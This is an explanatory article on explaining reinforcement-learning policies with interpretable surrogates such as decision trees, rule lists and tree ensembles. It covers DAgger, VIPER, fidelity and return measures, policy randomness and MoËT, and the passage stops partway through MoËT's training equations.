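# Explaining a Policy with Several Interpretable Surrogates or with Probabilistic Rules

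## Policies, surrogates and how an explanation is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that rewards some outcomes more than others. Training produces a policy: a function that takes a description of the current situation, the state, and returns an action or a probability for each action. Modern policies are usually deep neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why the agent chose a particular action. A common way to explain such a policy is to fit a small, readable model, such as a decision tree, to its behaviour and study that instead. A single such model can hide the policy's randomness and the existence of other small models that fit equally well but describe the behaviour differently. Most research on these problems uses simulated control tasks and video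 games with few actions, so its results may not carry over to larger systems.

### Deterministic and stochastic policies

Cart-pole is a standard test problem. A pole is hinged on a cart, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state s consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s). When the pole is almost upright, a policy might have π(left|s) = 0.6 and π(right|s) = 0.4, so it would push left about sixty times in a hundred visits to that state.

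A policy is deterministic if, in every state, one action has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. Developers often convert a stochastic policy into a deterministic one by always taking the most likely action, but the result is a different policy, which would push left every time in the state above.

### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a policy, so people can study the surrogate instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that build surrogates, 17 of which use decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds some threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that specifies an action.

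The basic method is ordinary supervised learning. One runs the policy, records each state and the action taken there, and trains the simple model to predict the action from the state. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) did this in *ReShap* with 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) per environment. For Atari games, they first compressed the screen images into 16 numerical features. They then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression (a model that turns weighted sums of features into action probabilities) to all the recorded pairs. The trees generally did best, and linear regression was the weakest in most settings.

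This recipe has a weakness: a surrogate's actions affect which states it sees next, so after a few mistakes it may reach situations that the original policy never entered and that the training data therefore lack. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If the imitator errs with probability ε on the states that the original policy visits, its extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that bound equals 100, which allows for failure at every step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a milder case in cart-pole. A tree matched the original network's forces well on recorded states, but when it controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the network applied smooth,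 damped forces.

Ross and colleagues' answer was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The literature calls the original policy the expert, teacher or oracle, and the imitator the student. In its simplest form the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the original policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a student on these pairs.
3. Run the student and record the states that it reaches.
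4. Label each of those states with the action that the original policy would take there, and add the new pairs to the dataset.
5. Train a new student on the whole dataset and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, one keeps the student that performs best in validation. The original policy provides all the labels, but the students generate more and more of the states, so the dataset fills with situations caused by the students' errors, each paired with the action that would correct them. Ross and colleagues prove that the student's performance shortfall relative to the original policy then grows as uTε, where ε is now measured on the students' own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can reduce performance if the original policy takes over afterwards. If the policy recovers quickly from a mistake, u is small, but if one mistake ends the episode, u can be as large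 as T and the advantage disappears. The method also requires the ability to query the original policy in arbitrary states.

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a variant for decision trees, VIPER, that concentrates on the states where a wrong action is expensive. It uses two quantities that many training algorithms estimate anyway. The action value Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the total to expect from following the policy straight away. VIPER gives each state the weight

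w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).

For a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, V(s) equals the largest Q(s,a), so the weight is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. If the two pushes in cart-pole have values 100 and 99 in one state and 100 and 20 in another, the weights are 1 and 80.

As in DAgger, each round of VIPER begins by running the latest tree (the original policy in the first round), labeling the visited states with the original policy's actions, and adding the resulting pairs to the dataset. VIPER then draws a training sample from all the accumulated pairs, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and trains the next tree on that sample. In the example, a pair from the second state is 80 times as likely to enter the sample as a pair from the first.

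VIPER can produce much smaller trees than DAgger. Bastani and colleagues compared the two on the Atari game Pong, using a short list of positions and velocities instead of the screen image. VIPER reached the maximum score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still do not strike the best balance between size and performance.

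VIPER's weighting suits someone who wants a small tree that plays well, but it is less suited to explanation. The tree gets little training in states where the choice of action hardly matters, so it can misdescribe the policy there and lose almost no reward. The problem is worse for stochastic policies. When the training algorithm supplies no action values, Bastani and colleagues substitute log π(a|s) for Q(s,a). The gap between the best and worst actions is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in a state where the policy splits 0.9 to 0.1, and only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4 where it splits 0.6 to 0.4, so the states in which the policy is most random get the least weight. Every label is also a single action, so the training data omit the split itself.

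### Fidelity, return and size

Action fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate's chosen action equals the policy's most likely action. Writing π̂ for the surrogate and s₁, …, s_N for the test states,

action fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₐ π̂(a|sᵢ) = argmaxₐ π(a|sᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they differ. Comparing with the most likely action matters for stochastic policies. If one compared with the action actually drawn, even a perfect copy that always names the likelier push would match only 60% of the time in the 0.6 to 0.4 state. A high score can also mean very little. In one of Qian and colleagues' runs, a policy for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout, and a one-word surrogate would have matched it perfectly.

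Distribution fidelity compares the probabilities themselves. Three measures are in common use, each computed in a state and then averaged over states:

- Total variation distance: TV = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(π‖π̂) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π̂(a|s)]
- Log-loss: L = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π̂(a|s)

Total variation runs from 0 to 1, and with two actions it is the absolute difference between the policy's and the surrogate's probabilities of pushing left. KL divergence is 0 when the distributions match and infinite when the surrogate gives zero probability to an action that the policy sometimes takes. Log-loss equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out π(a|s) is. One can estimate log-loss without access to the policy's probabilities, by averaging −ln π̂(aᵢ|sᵢ) over recorded actions. But wherever the policy is random, even a surrogate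 that matches it exactly has a log-loss above zero.

Three hypothetical surrogates show how much the measures can differ in the state where the policy pushes left with probability 0.6. The lowest possible log-loss in that state is 0.673.

| Surrogate's probability of left | Same top action | TV | KL | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | yes | 0.40 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.678 |
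| 0.45 | no | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.718 |

Action fidelity gives the top two rows the same score. It gives the third surrogate a failing score, even though that surrogate's probabilities are much closer to the policy's than those of the surrogate that always pushes left.

The order of the arguments in the log-loss also matters. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) studies policy distillation, the transfer of a policy from one model (the teacher) to another (the student). It shows that minimising log-loss as written above makes the student reproduce the teacher's distribution. If one swaps π and π̂, the best student is deterministic and always takes the teacher's most probable action, so a surrogate fitted this way would lose the randomness it was supposed to describe.

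Every fidelity score also depends on which states are averaged over. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes fidelity on the states that the original policy visits from fidelity on the states that the surrogate visits when it acts for itself. In 1,000 random grid worlds, Czarnecki and colleagues found that students trained on their own trajectories recovered the teacher's full performance in a third as many steps, on average, as students trained on the teacher's trajectories. Training on the teacher's trajectories was better only for matching the teacher along its own path, which they call an artificial scenario. That scenario is artificial if the surrogate will replace the policy, but an explanation of a policy that stays in use needs to match it on the states it visits, and DAgger and VIPER shift the training data away from those states.

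Return is the total reward collected in an episode, G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. Many papers report the average return, or a discounted version that multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) divide the surrogate's return by the policy's and look for a ratio near 1.

A good ratio does not imply a faithful surrogate. Bastani and colleagues construct an environment with two candidate surrogates. One agrees with the original policy in every state it visits except one but receives no reward, while the other disagrees almost everywhere but receives nearly the maximum. Bewley cites a less contrived case from simulated driving, where medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, although the largest matched the policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test data. He concludes that researchers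 must decide whether they want a readable replacement, which they should judge by return, or an account of the existing policy, which they should judge by fidelity. For the second purpose, a surrogate that outperforms the policy is a problem because it may conceal the policy's flaws. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) nonetheless chose a decision tree for its human study partly because the tree had outscored the policy it represented.

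Readability is the hardest of these properties to measure. Human studies test it directly, but most papers use size as a proxy, measured by the number of nodes or leaves in a tree, its depth, the number of rules, or the number of conditions per rule. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the non-zero coefficients in a rule set's conditions and action formulas, plus the conditions themselves. Two rules with a total size of 16 by that count match the original policy's performance on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. Bastani and colleagues needed a VIPER tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot. A person can trace any single decision through a tree of that size, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody could work through the computations of a deep VIPER tree unaided.

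### Three things called uncertainty

Suppose that a surrogate reports "left, 60%". The number could reflect any of three different facts.

The policy itself may push left six times in ten in a given state. This spread of π(a|s) is policy randomness. Recording more of the policy's behaviour gives a more precise estimate of this randomness but does not reduce it.

Alternatively, the policy may be indifferent, meaning that the two pushes have about the same action value, Q(s,left) ≈ Q(s,right). An indifferent policy can still be deterministic if it breaks the tie the same way every time. Random actions don't imply indifference either. For example, the teachers in Czarnecki and colleagues' grid worlds took a random action with probability 0.1 whatever the consequences.

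Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, show that indifference between actions affects how well a student learns. Their teachers were networks that estimate action values and choose the action with the highest. In the game Breakout, students trained only on the teacher's best action reached 77.6% of its score. Students trained by KL divergence on a full set of probabilities, computed from the action values, reached 94.7%. The students were also neural networks, so the experiment did not test readable surrogates. It does show how easily indifference can be confused with randomness, because the probabilities recorded how close the action values were, while the teacher did not choose its actions at random according to them.

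Finally, explanation uncertainty is doubt about which surrogate describes the policy. It arises from the data sampled, the model family or the fitting procedure. An older literature on extracting rules from neural networks, which Bewley reviews, assessed part of it with a criterion called consistency, which is how stable the rules are when the training conditions vary. The effect of model family shows up on cart-pole. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) obtained the maximum return both from a VIPER tree of depth 6 and from a model that draws one slanted line through the state space and pushes right on one side and left on the other. The tree's action fidelity was 97%, and the line model's was over 99%. Someone who saw only the tree would describe the policy differently from someone who saw only the line. More data can reduce the doubt that comes from sampling, but it may not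 settle the choice between a tree and a line.

A surrogate ensemble compares several surrogates of one policy or combines them into one prediction. Ensembles address explanation uncertainty when they show where the surrogates disagree, but some, such as mixtures of trees, serve mainly to raise fidelity. Probabilistic rules address policy randomness by using IF-THEN rules that give a probability for each action. Detecting indifference with either method also requires examining the action values.

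## What a single surrogate leaves out

Both problems with single surrogates, lost randomness and hidden alternatives, can occur even when action fidelity is high.

### Lost randomness

Suppose that a cart-pole policy pushes left with probability 0.6 in every state, and that its surrogate is the rule "always push left". Left is the policy's most likely action everywhere, so action fidelity is 100%. Other measures are much less favourable:

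- Agreement with the actions that the policy actually draws: 60%
- Total variation distance: ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4
- KL divergence from policy to surrogate: 0.6 ln(0.6/1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0) = ∞

Replacing the surrogate's zero probability of pushing right with a small number makes the KL divergence finite, but its value then depends mainly on the number chosen. The divergence is about 2.1 for 0.001 and 4.9 for 0.000001.

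Replacing action fidelity with agreement on sampled actions would favour the wrong surrogate. If the policy pushes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, a perfect copy that drew its own actions would match the policy's draws only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a rule that always pushes left would match them 60% of the time. The always-left rule also misrepresents longer stretches of behaviour. It predicts ten left pushes in a row every time, but the policy produces such a run with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

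Removing the randomness can also change the return. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, trained policies for a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The best possible return is 0.81. When training stopped early, the stochastic policies earned about 0.47 more, on average, than deterministic versions that always took the most likely action. One probable reason is that the grid world is itself deterministic, so a deterministic policy that returns to a state it has already visited repeats the same loop until time runs out, while a stochastic policy eventually breaks out. Garrido-Merchán then fitted short rule lists to the most likely actions, and these earned less than the stochastic policy in 10 of 15 training runs. The difference can also go the other way, because the most probable action is not always the most valuable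 one. However, some tasks, such as a corridor task described later, require randomness.

### Different surrogates of the same policy

Much of the work on surrogates fits only one type of model. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced SILVER, which describes a policy with a linear boundary between two actions. It first computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for the policy's choice among the features of the state. It then groups states with similar values, finds states on the border between the groups, and fits a linear regression to them. For one cart-pole policy, the resulting rule was to push left whenever

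−0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014 > 0,

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their velocities. Li and colleagues tested SILVER on cart-pole and a two-action version of Mountain Car, with 10 episodes per policy. All the cart-pole rules earned the maximum return of 500. This proves that a linear rule can balance the pole, but it doesn't establish that the networks behave like that rule.

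Qian and colleagues fitted linear rules to cart-pole policies and obtained returns comparable to SILVER's. For the policy trained with the same algorithm as the one above, their rule gives the pole's angle 6.5 times the weight of its angular velocity, whereas the SILVER rule weights the two equally. Part of this difference may come from the policies themselves, because the SILVER coefficients are those Li and colleagues published for their own networks.

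The main experiment in ReShap is a better test because it holds the policy fixed and varies the surrogate. Qian and colleagues trained policies with DQN, PPO and A2C. DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value, while PPO and A2C learn action probabilities. For each policy, they fitted the decision tree, the logistic regression and the linear regression to the same deterministic runs. Unlike SILVER, ReShap uses Shapley values only to interpret the results.

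The three environments differ in their actions and features. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft by choosing among four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. Its state consists of eight physical quantities, such as height, speed and tilt, so people can read the surrogates directly. The other two environments are Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. In both, 16 features with no obvious meaning replace the screen images.

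The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's. It omits A2C on the two Atari games.

| Environment | Policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
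| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The tree was the best surrogate on Ms. Pac-Man, but on RoadRunner and LunarLander the best surrogate depended on the policy. Linear regression did badly because it treats the action's number as a quantity and rounds its output to the nearest action. In LunarLander, the left, main and right engines are actions 1, 2 and 3. If the recorded actions in some region are half left and half right, their average is 2, so the surrogate fires the main engine.

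The A2C policies for the two Atari games are no test of the surrogates, because each policy took only one action. In Ms. Pac-Man it was action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and in RoadRunner it was action 4 in all 278,159. A surrogate that always predicts that action matches the record perfectly, and logistic regression cannot be fitted to data with only one action. The records also don't show how random the policies were. A2C learns a probability for each action, and a policy that gave one action a probability of 0.6 in every state would produce the same deterministic run as a policy that gave it a probability of 1.

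The choice of surrogate also affects what a person learns about a particular decision. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples for the PPO lander, the craft is descending, almost upright and hardly rotating. The logistic regression gives the left engine 38%, the right engine 31% and the main engine 28%. The published tree, which Qian and colleagues pruned to three levels for legibility, predicts the main engine because of the craft's downward speed. The full tree, which they used for the scores, might give another answer. Someone who saw only the pruned tree would take this for a clear-cut decision about descent, while the logistic regression suggests a near tie among three engines. One has to query the policy itself to find out which engine it fires.

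Those percentages are not evidence that the policy is random either. The logistic regression learned from a single recorded action per state, and it would give intermediate probabilities even for a deterministic policy wherever a linear formula could not separate the actions cleanly. The explanation accompanying a similar Ms. Pac-Man example, in which one action has a probability of 65%, refers to "a genuinely competitive state", but a deterministic policy could also produce that figure.

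The ranking of surrogate types can also depend on the training states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers, trained the three types of surrogate only on border states, with one state for each pair of actions. This gave 36 training examples for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner. For the DQN policy on Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression earned more than the tree, the reverse of the ReShap result.

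### Why fidelity and return diverge

On LunarLander with DQN, the tree matched 78.0% of the policy's actions but earned 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression matched 73.0% and earned 198.4%. The 198.4% is less surprising given that Qian and colleagues describe this DQN agent as one of the weaker ones. If a policy earns 50 points, for example, a surrogate needs only 99 to reach 198%.

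An identity that Garrido-Merchán uses shows how a surrogate with fewer disagreements can lose more return. Let π be a deterministic policy, π̂ a deterministic surrogate, J the expected discounted return and D the set of states in which the two disagree. Then

J(π) − J(π̂) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ_{s∈D} d(s) A(s).

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. A(s) is how much the surrogate would gain by taking the policy's action once in s and then returning to its own rules. It is positive if the surrogate's choice was worse than the policy's and negative if it was better. States where the two agree contribute nothing.

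With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the sum is 100. Suppose one surrogate disagrees with the policy in 22% of all visits. The disagreement is harmless in 21% of all visits, and A(s) = 50 in the other 1%, so the surrogate loses 100 × 0.01 × 50 = 50 points. A second surrogate disagrees in 27% of visits, but its choices there are slightly better than the policy's, with A(s) = −0.2 on average, so it gains 100 × 0.27 × 0.2 = 5.4 points. Something similar could happen in LunarLander, where firing the wrong engine high above the ground leaves time to recover, but the same mistake just before touchdown may cause a crash.

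One can therefore infer very little about return from the disagreement rate alone. Garrido-Merchán also used the disagreement rate to compute a worst-case loss, assuming that every disagreement lowers return as much as possible. For the fully trained grid-world policies, this bound was about 990, whereas the actual difference in return was about 0.07, in the surrogates' favour. The surrogates did better because none of their departures from the policy was a mistake in any of the 15 runs.

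Researchers had tried to address the conflict between fidelity and return before ReShap. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that VIPER favours reward over agreement because its training objective contains no explicit measure of fidelity. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return when it evaluates a surrogate:

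η(π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²,

where a larger η gives more weight to fidelity. In practice, FIPE approximates this objective by keeping up to ten candidate surrogates, testing each new one on a small scale and discarding the worst.

Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. When controlling three marines, FIPE's decision trees matched 89% of the original policy's actions, compared with 72% for DAgger and 66% for VIPER. FIPE's trees also won 88% of their battles, compared with 77% for DAgger and 78% for VIPER. Adding fidelity to the objective did not reduce performance in this case.

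The results were quite different with eight marines. Liu and colleagues also tried FIPE with a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the action from the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between actions.

| Surrogate | Actions matched | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
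| FIPE nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The DAgger tree and the support vector machine matched almost the same share of actions, but the support vector machine won more than three times as often. The two most successful models are harder to read than a small tree. Liu and colleagues concede that their extracted models cannot entirely replace the original policies. Their results do not measure randomness, because the reported agreement counts only matching actions, even though the penalty compares probabilities.

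### How the test states affect the score

A surrogate's average fidelity score can be high even when it agrees poorly with the policy in the states being explained. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured this effect for classifiers, but the same problem arises for policies. Burger trained a neural network to separate two classes of points in a plane and chose 50 locations where the network gave each class a probability of about 0.5. For each location, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's classifications of 3,000 nearby points and tested it on another 4,500.

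To score the surrogates, Burger defined target-model skill as

skill = 1 − D(surrogate)/D(reference),

where D is the mean squared difference from the network's probabilities. The reference is a simple predictor, in this case one that always gives the network's average probability over the training points. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means that the surrogate is worse than the reference.

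The surrogates' average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 near the location each was meant to explain. This inner zone held 4.3% of the test points, while 78.3% fell in the outermost zone, where the surrogates fitted best. A fidelity score for a lander could be misleading in the same way if the spacecraft spent most of its time high above the ground.

Comparing a surrogate with a reference also shows when its score is high for trivial reasons. For the single-action A2C policies, a reference that always predicts the recorded action makes no errors, so skill, which divides by the reference's error, is undefined. In the cart-pole example, the always-left rule has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a reference that gives each push a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.01. The rule's skill is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.01 = −15, even though its action fidelity is 100%.

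Burger's surrogates learned from class labels, which discard information because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. But training on the probabilities themselves only reduced the squared error in the inner zone from 0.1094 to 0.1093, probably because a logistic regression's straight boundary could not follow the network's curved one. Recording a policy's probabilities is therefore not enough if the surrogate is too simple to reproduce them.

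In another experiment, Burger fitted linear surrogates to a classifier of census data and varied how the training points were generated. Shuffling the features of those points changed which feature had the largest coefficient in up to 20% of 250 cases, and drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. The error on held-out data stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. People who relied on the coefficients would therefore have received different explanations from surrogates with almost the same fidelity.

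### When one surrogate may be enough

A single surrogate may be enough if the policy is nearly deterministic and the surrogate replaces it in use. If the policy always gives its most likely action a probability of at least 0.99, a surrogate that always picks that action has a total variation distance of at most 0.01 from the policy. Once the surrogate is in control, people need to understand the surrogate itself. Other simple models may have fitted the original network equally well, but they do not describe the system now running.

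Whether a policy is deterministic enough depends partly on the length of the task. A policy that takes its most probable action with probability 0.99 at each step will take a different action about five times in a 500-step episode, on average. If those other actions help it escape loops, a deterministic replacement may perform worse.

The rule lists in Garrido-Merchán's grid world are surrogates made for use. They are written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the first rule that applies determines the action. For the fully trained policies, six rules were enough for the best possible return in every run. For policies whose training had stopped early, Garrido-Merchán edited the rules and kept only changes that increased the return. The edited programs reached the optimum in 14 of 15 runs, but their fidelity to the original stochastic policy was only about 0.71. Garrido-Merchán calls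 such a program repaired, as opposed to a faithful clone. Its rules completely explain what the program does, but they are a poor guide to the network's behaviour.

A surrogate that will take control also needs its own tests. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* measures how often the tree itself keeps the pole balanced for 1,000 steps, separately from how closely its forces match the network's.

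Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, is another reason to deploy the surrogate. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a separate tree to the policy of each agent in a team. A proof about the trees applies directly to the team's behaviour if the trees choose the actions, but if the networks choose them, the proof may fail wherever a network and its tree disagree. At a depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 decision nodes, so a surrogate that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to read.

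Deploying a surrogate does not help someone who wants to know why the original network acted as it did, such as an investigator after an accident. The investigator would still need a surrogate that matches the network in the states leading up to the accident, and to know whether other surrogates fit those states equally well.

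## Combining several surrogates into one prediction

A surrogate ensemble can combine its members' outputs into one prediction by averaging them, adding them, or using a gate, a function that selects or weights the members according to the state. Researchers developed these methods to make simple models more accurate. The combined models also output probabilities, which are easy to mistake for measures of the policy's randomness.

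### Averaging and summing small trees

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each tree on a different random sample of the recorded state-action pairs. From N recorded pairs, one draws N with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. After growing a tree on each of B such samples, one averages their predictions:

π̂(a|s) = (1/B) Σ_b π̂_b(a|s).

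Averaging helps because decision trees are unstable. The fitting algorithm chooses the first test from the data and every later test depends on it, so a few different pairs can change the whole tree. Suppose that a tree's prediction in some state has variance σ² from sample to sample, and that the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

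With σ² = 0.04, ρ = 0.3 and 20 trees, the variance of the averaged prediction is 0.0134, about a third of the variance of one tree. Adding more trees cannot reduce it below 0.012, because the samples overlap and the trees share some of their errors.

Bagging also does not reduce error caused by the trees being too simple. Suppose a cart-pole policy pushes right whenever the pole's angle plus its angular velocity, θ + θ̇, is positive, and each tree may contain only one test. Every tree then tests the angle or the angular velocity alone, regardless of its training sample, so the average only roughly approximates the policy's slanted boundary.

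Boosting reduces this second kind of error, which statisticians call bias. It trains small trees one after another, each to correct the sum of the trees before it. With two actions, let F(s) be the running sum and let p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−F(s))) be the resulting probability of pushing right. Gradient boosting repeats three steps:

1. For each recorded pair, compute the residual yᵢ − p(sᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 if the policy pushed right and 0 if it pushed left.
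2. Fit a small tree h to the residuals.
3. Replace F with F + ηh, where η is a small step size such as 0.1.

If the policy pushed right where p(s) = 0.3, the residual is 0.7, and the next tree will tend to raise F there. Where p(s) = 0.95, the residual is 0.05. In the slanted example, some one-test trees add steps along the angle axis and others along the angular-velocity axis. Their sum equals zero along a staircase that follows the true boundary. But after too many rounds, new trees fit noise in the sample, so boosting can increase variance while it reduces bias. Practitioners therefore usually bag deep trees and boost shallow ones.

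*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (Brown and Petrik, 2018) was an early application of boosting to a trained agent. Brown and Petrik recorded the states an agent visited and the actions it took, then fitted a boosted ensemble of regression trees to these pairs. In their version of cart-pole, which limits episodes to 200 steps, the ensemble reached the limit in every episode, while the original agent, a neural network, sometimes did not. In Mountain Car, the ensemble only matched the return of an agent trained with SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values. Brown and Petrik believe that the cart-pole network had overfitted and that the ensemble resisted overfitting, but they did not test this explanation. They describe both environments as quite simple.

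Brown and Petrik also warn that insights from the trees may not hold for the original agent, since the trees learned only from its recorded behaviour. In their cart-pole experiment, for example, the ensemble never dropped the pole but the network sometimes did, so the two must act differently in at least some of the states that lead to failure. The experiment compared only returns, so it does not show where the two differ or how often.

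Brown and Petrik propose measuring readability by counting nodes, and they argue that a few small trees could be as easy to interpret as one slightly deeper tree. By that count, a full tree of depth 6, with 127 nodes, is similar to ten full trees of depth 3, with 150 nodes in total. But a person can trace a decision through the single tree with six tests, while the ensemble requires 30 tests and adding ten numbers. For this reason, some methods, described later, compress a finished ensemble into a shorter set of rules.

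### Sums trained directly on the task

Brown and Petrik also boosted trees directly from rewards. In cart-pole, these ensembles needed 8,000 to 10,000 episodes to approach the maximum return, while a neural network first reached it around episode 400. An ensemble trained this way is itself the policy, not a surrogate for another agent, so there is no fidelity to measure. Two later systems of the same kind are useful mainly for showing what a sum of small models looks like to a reader.

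Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action its own list of weighted rules. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ β_{a,i} φ_{a,i}(s),

where φ_{a,i}(s) is 1 if the state meets all the conditions of rule i and 0 otherwise, and β_{a,i} is the rule's weight. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Boosting builds the initial lists. In later updates, the algorithm removes the rule with the smallest absolute weight, adds a new one and recalculates all the weights, so the lists do not grow. With ten rules per action, the system matched a DQN network on Mountain Car, with a return of about −148 for each. On Taxi, in which a driver collects and delivers passengers, it scored −21.5 and the network scored 3.3. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules.

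Yang and colleagues' Blackjack rules show why rules whose weights are added cannot be read in isolation. One rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking if the player's hand is worth at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 if the hand is worth 8 to 20 and the dealer shows at least 9. Yang and colleagues read a version of the second rule as a suggestion to risk another card. But a hand of 20 against a dealer's 9 satisfies both rules, which together subtract 0.189 from the value of sticking. A third rule subtracts 0.769 from the value of taking a card if the hand is worth at least 17 and has no ace that can count as 11. For a hand of 20 without such an ace, sticking is still the better choice on these three rules alone. The weights are contributions to expected reward, so a weight of 0.349 does not mean that the agent sticks 35% of the time.

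*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combines soft decision trees for teams of agents. Each node in a soft tree sends the observation left with a probability computed from a weighted sum of all the features, and right with the remaining probability, so every observation reaches every leaf to some degree. The trees also keep a memory of earlier steps. Each agent adds up the outputs of 32 trees of depth 3, a method based on bagging and intended to reduce variance. Training was unstable with few trees and usually converged quickly with 32 to 64.

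In StarCraft II battles, the MIXRTs team won 84.8% of the time with eight marines against nine, compared with 75.8% for a standard neural-network method. With five marines against six, it won 71.9% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the neural-network method. Each agent always took its highest-valued action during these tests, so the probabilities inside the trees are weights in a formula and do not describe random behaviour.

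### How a gated mixture of trees works

A sum or an average uses every member in every state. A gated mixture can instead divide the states among its members, so that each one has a simpler job. Vasic and colleagues designed MoËT, short for mixture of expert trees, to imitate trained agents in this way. Its members are decision trees, which the literature calls experts, and its predictions are

π̂(a|s) = Σⱼ gⱼ(s) π̂ⱼ(a|s).

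Here π̂ⱼ(a|s) is the probability that tree j gives to action a. The gate computes the weight of tree j as

gⱼ(s) = exp(θⱼ·s) / Σₖ exp(θₖ·s),

where θⱼ·s is a weighted sum of the state's features. The gate's weights are positive and add up to 1. With two trees, the weights are equal along a flat boundary that can run through the state space at any angle. The tests inside each tree compare one feature with a threshold, so a single tree can cut the space only at right angles to the axes.

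The recorded data contain states and actions but do not specify which tree should handle each state. MoËT's training therefore alternates between estimating this assignment and improving the trees and the gate, a method called expectation-maximisation. Training starts with a random gate, and each round involves three calculations.

**Responsibilities.** For recorded pair i, with state sᵢ and action aᵢ, the responsibility of tree j is

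hᵢⱼ = gⱼ(sᵢ) π̂ⱼ(aᵢ|sᵢ) / Σₖ gₖ(sᵢ) π̂ₖ(aᵢ|sᵢ).

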